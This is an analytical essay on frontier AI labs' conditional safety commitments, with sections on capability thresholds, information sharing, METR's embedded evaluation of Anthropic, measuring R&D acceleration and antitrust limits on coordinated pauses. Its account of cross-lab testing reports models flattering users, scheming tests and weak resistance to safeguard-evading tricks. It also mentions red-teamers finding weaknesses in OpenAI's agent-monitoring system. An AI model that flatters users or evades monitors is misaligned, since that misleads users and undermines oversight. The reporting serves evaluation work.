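Shortly before November 9, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On November 10 it told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) points out that the November 9 and 10 statements can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's rate of progress. A rival whose promise took effect when Anthropic met the threshold would still need to know which statement counted.

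The definition had also been changing. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If capabilities normally advance by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase, whereas researchers who work twice as fast may achieve much less because they are still short of chips. In July Anthropic clarified that it has not crossed the threshold if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall rate of progress stays the same.

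These were reasonable clarifications, and Anthropic logged them publicly. But the policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and three of those five revised the definition of a threshold. Labs that wanted to rely on the policy in an agreement would have to name a version and decide what happens when Anthropic issues a new one.

Anthropic has also changed what it must show. Under version 2.0 of its policy, in 2024, it had to make a positive case that its models were far enough below each threshold. In February 2026, while an updated form of that policy was still in force, Anthropic reported that ruling out the automated-research threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The current policy treats this threshold as crossed if Anthropic determines that it has been. Doubt, which used to be a reason for more safeguards, can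 now more easily be a reason to wait for evidence. OpenAI gave doubt more weight in August, when it announced that it could not rule out a Critical capability and began to prepare for one.

A delay of a few months in reaching a verdict could matter. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a lab that thought the race might soon end kept its promise only if its rivals could detect cheating within three months. METR had much better access than any competitor, yet it published its doubts almost four months after the date its review covered.

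### Promises that depend on rivals

All three labs have written competitors into their policies, but they have not done so in the same way.

OpenAI's clause applies if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. When it published the framework, OpenAI wrote that in that case "we may adjust our requirements." It would first have to confirm what the rival had done, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Before 2025 OpenAI had said it would not release any model it rated above "medium" risk, so Fortune (2025) reported the clause as a loosening. OpenAI reasons that someone else's unsafe release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, and that its own safeguards then prevent less harm.

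This clause lets a lab become laxer when others are lax. The condition about overall risk should limit that, but it restrains OpenAI least when the rival has been most reckless, because a second model that provides dangerous help may add little risk if anyone can already get that help from a competitor's model. The promise to keep safeguards above the rival's sets a minimum, but the least careful company determines its level. If three labs had safeguards worth 8, 7 and 2 on a scale of 10, and the first two had OpenAI's clause, both could move down to just above 2. Under the laxest-limit rule, each lab at least has to keep to the limit it sets for the others, whereas here the third lab has promised nothing.

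Google DeepMind's reasoning is similar, but it concerns whether to adopt safeguards in the first place. In its February 2025 framework, the company said that some safeguards have much less social value if only one company uses them. It called these safeguards "recommendations for the industry collectively" and said that its own adoption of the framework's procedures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This is close to a conditional commitment, but Google DeepMind did not specify how many companies would have to take part or what evidence it would accept, so a rival cannot tell what it would get in return for adopting similar procedures.

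Anthropic's policy is the most elaborate. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens and what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The two lists are nearly the same for help with known biological weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry. They differ most on automated research, where Anthropic expects the danger to develop fastest. It recommends that each developer make a strong argument that even government-backed hackers or the developer's own chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. For its own part, Anthropic promises to publish risk reports and carry out projects such as experimental security research and comprehensive logging of its AI development.

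An appendix adds promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply once Anthropic has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
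- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay until it does.
- If one competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The second and third promises make Anthropic stricter when others are strict, which is the purpose of a conditional commitment. A competitor can oblige Anthropic to slow down by building strong safeguards and proving that they work, provided that all the other leading labs do the same. This rewards openness, because Anthropic doesn't have to respond to safeguards it can't observe.

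Neither of the first two promises applies if a rival will soon have an equally capable model and Anthropic can't tell how well the rival will protect it. The first requires Anthropic to be clearly ahead, and the second requires strong evidence of the rival's safeguards. One careless or secretive lab is enough to create this situation, which seems typical of an ordinary race. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. It says it may also pause in other circumstances, but a rival can't rely on a pause that Anthropic hasn't promised.

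Anthropic's policy also lets it be laxer when others are lax. It may go ahead with a model despite high risk across the industry by arguing that other companies' models pose much of that risk anyway. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects a majority of the board. These procedural checks are stronger than OpenAI's, but Anthropic does not promise in this case to stay safer than its competitors.

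Anthropic says it gave up its unconditional promise because, if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the company has abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. According to thezvi, Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing sacrifices Anthropic has made for safety, including supporting California's law and using very strict filters on biology.

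Gan's model partly supports Calvin, because in it a lab that holds back alone still reduces the risk. But that lab also keeps its computing power and continues its safety research, so the model leaves out the loss that Anthropic fears. Anthropic has a good argument against pausing alone indefinitely, but a weaker one against promising a short pause, because it would probably lose less influence that way.

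### What experts agree on

Independent experts may be able to agree on thresholds even if the companies can't. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 people from leading labs, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 statements about what labs should do. For several practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly.

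One of the survey's statements was that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Respondents on average agreed with this too, but the word "sufficiently" leaves the threshold open. Someone who thought dangerous models were decades away could agree with the statement, and so could someone who would already have stopped training. The survey is good evidence that specialists supported if-then commitments in principle, but it can't show that they would have stopped at the same point.

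The survey is also a limited guide to what labs would agree to. The researchers invited people they considered leading experts, and those most concerned about safety may have been the most likely to reply. The survey came before the first company policies, so respondents did not have to choose between actual thresholds or consider what a lab would lose by pausing while rivals carried on. In its March 2025 comparison, METR still saw no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

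### How far a common limit already exists

The thresholds published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree in substance on biological weapons, partly on automated research and only slightly on cyberattack. These differences would become clear if the three labs tried to build a common commitment from the laxest threshold in each category.

The labs' published thresholds would give them a usable shared limit on biological weapons. The labs would still have to settle how much damage counts and which year's tools to compare with, but they already have similar people and weapons in mind. For automated research, OpenAI's Critical threshold would put the limit at roughly a fivefold acceleration, well beyond the point that Anthropic says it has reached. There would be no shared limit for cyberattacks, because Anthropic has not set one.

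Comparing these thresholds probably understates what the labs would accept, since most of them describe what a company will do by itself. A lab might agree to stricter thresholds if its rivals had to follow them too. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are the clearest published sign of what those might be, and they go well beyond its own plans. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent recommendations.

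The labs would also need to agree on what a company must do once it reaches a limit. Their policies on this are becoming more alike, but also harder to compare. Anthropic used to attach a list of required controls to each level of capability, but now considers such lists too rigid and wants developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe. OpenAI moved in the same direction in September 2026, when it called in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. For now, OpenAI only aspires to make this documentation a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

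An argument can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the list of controls was drawn up, but a rival can check a list more easily than judge an argument. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether they are good enough. It suggests that independent auditors or standards organizations could do this by voluntary arrangement until governments create such bodies.

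## What labs have shared, and what outsiders could check

Independent auditors would need information that labs mostly keep to themselves. Labs have been promising to share more of it since 2023, when the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, and Apple joined a year later. xAI is not among the sixteen signatories. One commitment was to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities, safety concerns and attempts to get around safeguards.

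In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping to the wording of the pledge, and collected what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 363 of 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

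The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst with 13.3%. Four of the indicators concern information sharing:

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or other mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |
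| Shares non-public information with a government | 2 of 16 |

The perfect score in the first row means very little, because all sixteen companies got the point for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and the researchers weren't sure that members tell each other about risks there. Without that row, the companies earned 18 of 48 possible points, or 37.5%. The two companies in the last row are OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements that let the institute test their models.

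A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The companies promised to publish evidence of what they did only in the commitment on public reporting, so one that quietly warned its competitors about a dangerous capability would get no credit. But when Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories directly in 2024, the six that replied also gave less evidence of progress on information sharing than on testing and watermarking. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. Stein-Perlman gave much the same advice about conditional commitments.

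### What the labs tell each other

The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the highest scores. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. One of the 30 indicators was belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and membership earned most of the points for it, but this explains only about three percentage points of the gap. Perhaps companies that already took the commitments seriously were more likely to join.

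In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A lab that discovers a new way around safeguards, for example, can warn the others before the method spreads. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders know little about how often members use the agreement or what they hold back.

The best-known use of this sharing has been commercial as much as protective. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to catch Chinese competitors that copy their models by training on those models' answers. The labs have a common opponent in this case, and a lab loses nothing when its rivals also block the copying. A warning that its own next model is dangerous would be much more awkward to share, because its rivals would also learn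 how far along the lab is.

### Two labs test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its findings in August. The labs turned off some of the usual safeguards so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. It found that o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, behaved about as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic's models to help with simulated misuse. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users by agreeing when it shouldn't have.

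OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put the developer's instructions above the user's, resisted tricks that get around safeguards, made false statements, or schemed. The models did well at following the developer's instructions over the user's and less well at resisting some of the tricks. In the tests for false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong.

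Which lab's models did better on that last test depends on how refusals are scored. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 20 right and 10 wrong, while another declines 10 and gets 50 right and 40 wrong. The first makes a quarter as many false statements but gives less than half as many correct answers. Two labs with a common threshold for "reliability" would have to decide in advance how to count a refusal.

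OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, because each lab knows its own models much better and had different access to the other's. A lab also designs its tests around the failures it has seen in its own models, and may miss those of a rival. The exercise showed that competitors can test each other's models without sharing their methods, and that a lab will publish results that make its rival look good. But both labs tested models that were already publicly available. A lab breaking a promise about pace would probably do so with unreleased models.

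backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes an exercise that came closer to those models. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies. Using one evaluator for four labs removes some of the difficulty of comparison. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve what non-public evidence METR used in the public one.

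### Measuring how fast a lab is moving

A test of one model shows what it can do, but labs that agreed on pacing would also need to know how quickly the next one will be better. Anthropic proposed three measures in September 2026:

- The share of AI research that AI itself carries out. If models do more of the work of building models, progress can speed up without the lab hiring anyone or buying chips.
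- The oversight of AI agents, or how well the company checks what its models do when they work on their own. A lab that hands over work faster than it can check it is moving too fast for its own safeguards, even if its benchmark scores look ordinary.
- The division of compute, such as how much goes to improving capabilities and how much to safety.

Anthropic's data on automation already allow rough forecasts. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from them that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research in mid-2027, and thought near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.) This extrapolation assumes that the last parts of the job are no harder to automate than the first, but they may well be harder.

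Rivals have published figures of their own choosing instead. OpenAI released perplexity scores. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes. It also reported no significant speed-up in its progress. Claude likewise wrote a "large majority" of Anthropic's new production code, as Benzinga (2026) reported in August, yet Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster. A rival can therefore learn little about a lab's pace from the share of code that AI writes. The two companies might differ in how much AI speeds up their work, or they might be measuring different things, and nobody can tell which from what they have published.

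The division of compute looks like the easiest of Anthropic's measures to check, because computers keep records of the jobs they run. Labelling those jobs is difficult. A project that teaches a model to find errors in its own work could count as safety research, but it would also make the model more useful. If a limit applied only to capability research, every lab would have a reason to label such projects as safety research.

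### Why the size of a training run is a poor guide

Tracking how much computation goes into each model would be simpler for the labs, but Kaplan's December 2026 article for Anthropic, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives a strong reason not to rely on it. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Kaplan writes that public estimates have typically been too high. Better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than bigger training runs.

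*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), an outside study, estimated the gain from better algorithms at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a lab that kept to a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations could after one year train a model that would previously have needed 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and after two years one that would have needed 36 × 10<sup>26</sup>. To keep capability constant, the labs would have to cut the cap to a sixth every year and agree on how fast algorithms were improving. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, so some of the models Kaplan describes would seem to fall outside it.

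Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to test ideas, most of which never make it into a finished model. This is a reason to monitor a lab's total compute and how the lab uses it, not just the size of its largest training run.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most thorough outside look so far at a frontier lab's pace. METR worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and published it on November 5. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop the acceleration.

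thezvi reproduces METR's summary of what it saw:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and what the models spent on them
- the history of Anthropic's gains in algorithmic efficiency
- figures for training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents
- internal surveys and documents on how much AI was contributing to research
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance that left out the most sensitive ones.

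Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. Two of its specialists in measuring the speed-up often met with METR's team.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The clearest public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

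METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which fits Kaplan's account. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

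Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The estimate of a doubling is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. The benchmarks cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may overstate the improvement in messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. But the estimate could also be too low, because the pace may still be rising as AI takes over more of the research.

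This uncertainty would be a serious problem for a pacing agreement. Suppose the labs had promised to keep to 1.5 times the old rate. METR's range runs from below that limit to twice as much, so even an evaluator with what METR called unprecedented access could have said only that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise. Labs would have to decide in advance whether a probable breach is enough to release them from their own promises.

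The assessment also shows how little outsiders can learn from released models. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic had finished training one of these in July, and more than three months later its rivals still could not test it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lag like this lets a firm build a lead unseen.

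### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and state which findings depended on that material.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic was still weighing the pros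 and cons.

METR objects that much of the removed evidence can be read in more than one way. Its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. Readers can't weigh the alternatives or compare the evidence with what they know from elsewhere, so they have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. One example is the finding that nothing seemed likely to hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. METR changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times as it learned more, and said it was not confident in the result. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

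McCandlish's argument is strong for methods. In Gan's model, labs would race less if they all published their methods at once, but a lab that publishes alone mostly helps its rivals catch up. The argument is weaker for figures that only describe speed, because a rival can't copy an algorithm from a number like 1.9. Yet the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, as the Associated Press reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Those are the estimates a rival would most want to see before promising to slow down.

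Anthropic's August risk report shows what outsiders can miss when they see only the public version. In that version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a true factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. "Less than double" was a defensible description of 1.97, but a lab that had promised to slow down once Anthropic reached two would have seen no reason to do so in the public report.

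METR hasn't always objected to redactions. In October 2025, it found that Anthropic's public reasons for its redactions justified them on balance (METR, 2025). Its reviews can also change what a lab publishes. METR (2026) criticised the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and Anthropic planned changes in response. Even with those changes, METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). Six months later, METR was measuring that kind of speed-up.

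### Evaluators with a desk in the building

McCandlish described METR's assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators that Amodei had promised in September as part of a wider plan for slowing down. The embedded evaluators have more freedom to publish. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six-person team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

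Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

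On paper, this is a large improvement on the August assessment, when Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public. The difference will matter most if the embedded team learns something about pace that Anthropic would rather keep from its competitors. Anthropic still describes information about compute and training as too sensitive to publish, and it isn't obvious how such a finding would fit the permitted categories.

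Other limits are more practical. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

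A bank also can't ask its inspectors to leave, whereas Anthropic invited METR in. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the labs for its work, but it accepts access and free use of their models, and could do little of this work without them. That gives it some reason to avoid upsetting the labs. Still, METR was willing to publish that Anthropic had understated its acceleration, which suggests that this pressure hasn't been decisive.

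OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement and has already given outsiders temporary access. METR's *Updates* lists a test in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year and also found weaknesses. Outsiders can find flaws during a three-week visit if the lab wants to improve its system, but they can't tell from that visit whether the lab keeps a promise for the rest of the year.

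### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an evaluator with good access to files and tools depends on employees who will tell it where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

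The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

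Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers passed on and what the policies allowed. Both could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to help an evaluator. OpenAI did not prevent METR from publishing the weaknesses in its monitoring system two weeks later, which suggests it had not stopped working with outsiders altogether.

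Whoever is right, employees at other labs will have noticed that a conversation with an approved evaluator can end a career. They may now check with a lawyer before answering questions, or volunteer nothing beyond what the evaluator asks. An agreement between labs could reduce this problem by specifying what staff may tell an evaluator and protecting those who stay within the rules. Anthropic's encouragement to its employees is a step toward this, but the company could withdraw it more easily than a contractual right.

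### What rivals can see, and what they would need

Labs are most open about information that costs them little to share. For a conditional commitment, they would need to go further on some kinds of information but not on all of them:

| | What others can see now | What a conditional commitment would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Tests of released models, and occasional figures for internal ones | The same tests at every lab, soon after training |
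| Capability methods | Very little about what drives recent progress | Nothing, if an evaluator can check the limit without revealing them |
| Safety methods | Published research and some results of testing each other's models | Little more, though sharing makes restraint cheaper |
| Incidents | What labs choose to report, and METR's occasional investigations | A deadline for telling the other labs |
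| Pace | A rough outside estimate for Anthropic, and figures that rivals chose for themselves | One measure for all, precise enough to reveal a breach |
| Compliance | METR's embedded team at Anthropic, and OpenAI's promise of a similar one | Evaluators at every participating lab, free to report a breach |

The labs could therefore keep their most valuable secrets. Each would have to give an evaluator enough access to determine whether the lab is within the limit, and let the evaluator share the result with the other labs. METR's assessment of Anthropic already works a little like this, since METR published its conclusion without most of the evidence.

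METR thinks the public has to put too much trust in a verdict given without evidence. Competing labs may find such a verdict easier to accept. If the same organization had people inside each lab, every lab would know from experience how hard those people look and how readily they accept excuses. METR would need many more staff to do this. The roughly $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026 would pay for a larger team, but each lab would still have to agree to let it in.

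## Whether competition law allows labs to agree on a pause

An evaluator with people inside every frontier lab could report breaches and, if it found a dangerous model at one lab, tell the others to stop work on similar models. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a scheme of this kind but left open whether competitors could lawfully agree to it. Under US law, the versions most likely to be illegal are those in which labs make the firmest promises to each other.

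### Five steps and four versions

The scheme works like this:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models, restricts access to similar ones already on the market and publishes no related research.
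3. The other developers receive notice of the failure. They also stop developing and releasing similar models.
4. The developer of the failed model isolates it, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with an auditor's help.
5. Work resumes once the model passes further tests, which could be harder than the ones it failed.

Unlike a general moratorium, this scheme lets labs keep working until something specific goes wrong. Alaga and Schuett want the trigger to be rare because a pause is intrusive. But they don't define which models count as "similar", and labs would probably argue about it. If lab A's model fails, lab C has to stop work on a model that hasn't failed anything, and it can't tell whether its model resembles A's without learning something about A's. Alaga and Schuett also expect the other labs to want to restart before A does, so it matters who decides when the pause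 ends.

They describe four versions:

- **Voluntary pausing.** No lab promises anything. Labs publish their test results before release, and public pressure does the rest. This is the easiest version to start and the one Alaga and Schuett like least, since a lab can ignore the pressure.
- **A pausing agreement.** The labs sign a contract with each other. They commission outside tests, notify each other of failures and monitor each other's compliance. A lab that breaks the contract pays a penalty, although a rich one might decide to pay it and carry on.
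- **A mutual auditor.** Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, which tests the models, tells every lab when one fails and decides when work may resume. Alaga and Schuett find this version especially promising, but they expect labs to hesitate before giving one auditor so much power.
- **A legal requirement.** The law obliges labs to test and pause, and a regulator notifies the other labs and fines those that disobey.

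### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts consider no justification for them.

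The main legal risk of a pause is that it limits output. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake half as many loaves, the price of bread will rise even if they never discuss prices. Labs that agree to stop developing and releasing models are also agreeing to supply less than they otherwise would, and their customers would keep paying for models that had stopped improving. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a court could therefore find the pause illegal per se.

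Courts do make exceptions to the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply it because a sport can't exist unless the competing teams agree on some rules. Courts may also avoid the rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). A coordinated AI pause would be unfamiliar to courts, but no lab could count on an exception for that reason.

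Even then, the court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results, so defendants can't excuse an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

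This is a problem for the labs because the economic case for a pause relies on that argument. In Gan's model, labs go too fast because they are competing for a prize, and a common rule helps by stopping them from competing on speed. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs than to engineers, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. But the second reason also applies to engineering, since a bridge collapse can kill people who never hired an engineer.

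State attorneys general and customers can sue, as well as the federal government, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-month pause costs each of 20 million subscribers $2 a month in lost improvements. Their losses would total $240 million, so the labs would owe them $720 million if they won.

### How the versions would fare

Felstead's articles and paper apply the law to each version:

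| Version | Have the labs agreed with each other? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | No, if each really decides alone | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Yes, in a contract | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Not directly, but one lab's failed test stops the others | Uncertain, though easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | No, they are obeying the law | None under antitrust law |

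Alaga and Schuett, who say they aren't antitrust experts, suggested that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the problem. Felstead is less confident, because under the auditor's contracts, one lab's failure would still reduce another's output. An independent auditor with fixed tests and no discretion would help the labs argue for the rule of reason.

Two recent cases about casinos suggest how a court might view such contracts. Atlantic City casinos had used the same software to recommend room prices. In July 2026 a federal appeals court let customers pursue a claim that this amounted to an agreement, partly because the casinos allegedly knew that their competitors were also supplying private data, as Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) recounts. A different appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas casinos in 2025, although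 the allegations weren't identical. Labs with a mutual auditor would know that their rivals had signed the same contract, because otherwise they would have little reason to sign it. Separate contracts therefore seem to offer fairly weak protection against a claim that the labs had an agreement.

Felstead's most important point is that the features that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists. A lab won't rely on its rivals unless they have made a specific promise, must report failures, let somebody check their compliance and face penalties for a breach. A plaintiff could use the promise and the reporting rules to show what the labs had agreed, and the checks and penalties to show that they meant it. If three labs had signed a promise to stop training on the same day, a plaintiff would need little other evidence. A vague statement that everyone should slow down is much easier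 to defend in court, but it gives rivals almost nothing to rely on.

### Promises made in public

Labs may not avoid this problem by discussing a pause only in public. Anthropic made its conditional offer of June 2026 publicly, and a rival could announce its response publicly too, but an agreement doesn't have to be secret or written. The standard in a Justice Department manual that Felstead quotes is an "agreement, understanding or meeting of the minds".

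If lab A slows down regardless of what its rivals do, and lab B later slows down for its own reasons, they have not made an agreement. Courts accept that companies in a small industry watch each other and often act alike. Felstead uses OpenAI's charter to show where independent action might become an agreement. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing with a safer project, but in the charter it also promises to start assisting that project, which presumably requires the other company's consent.

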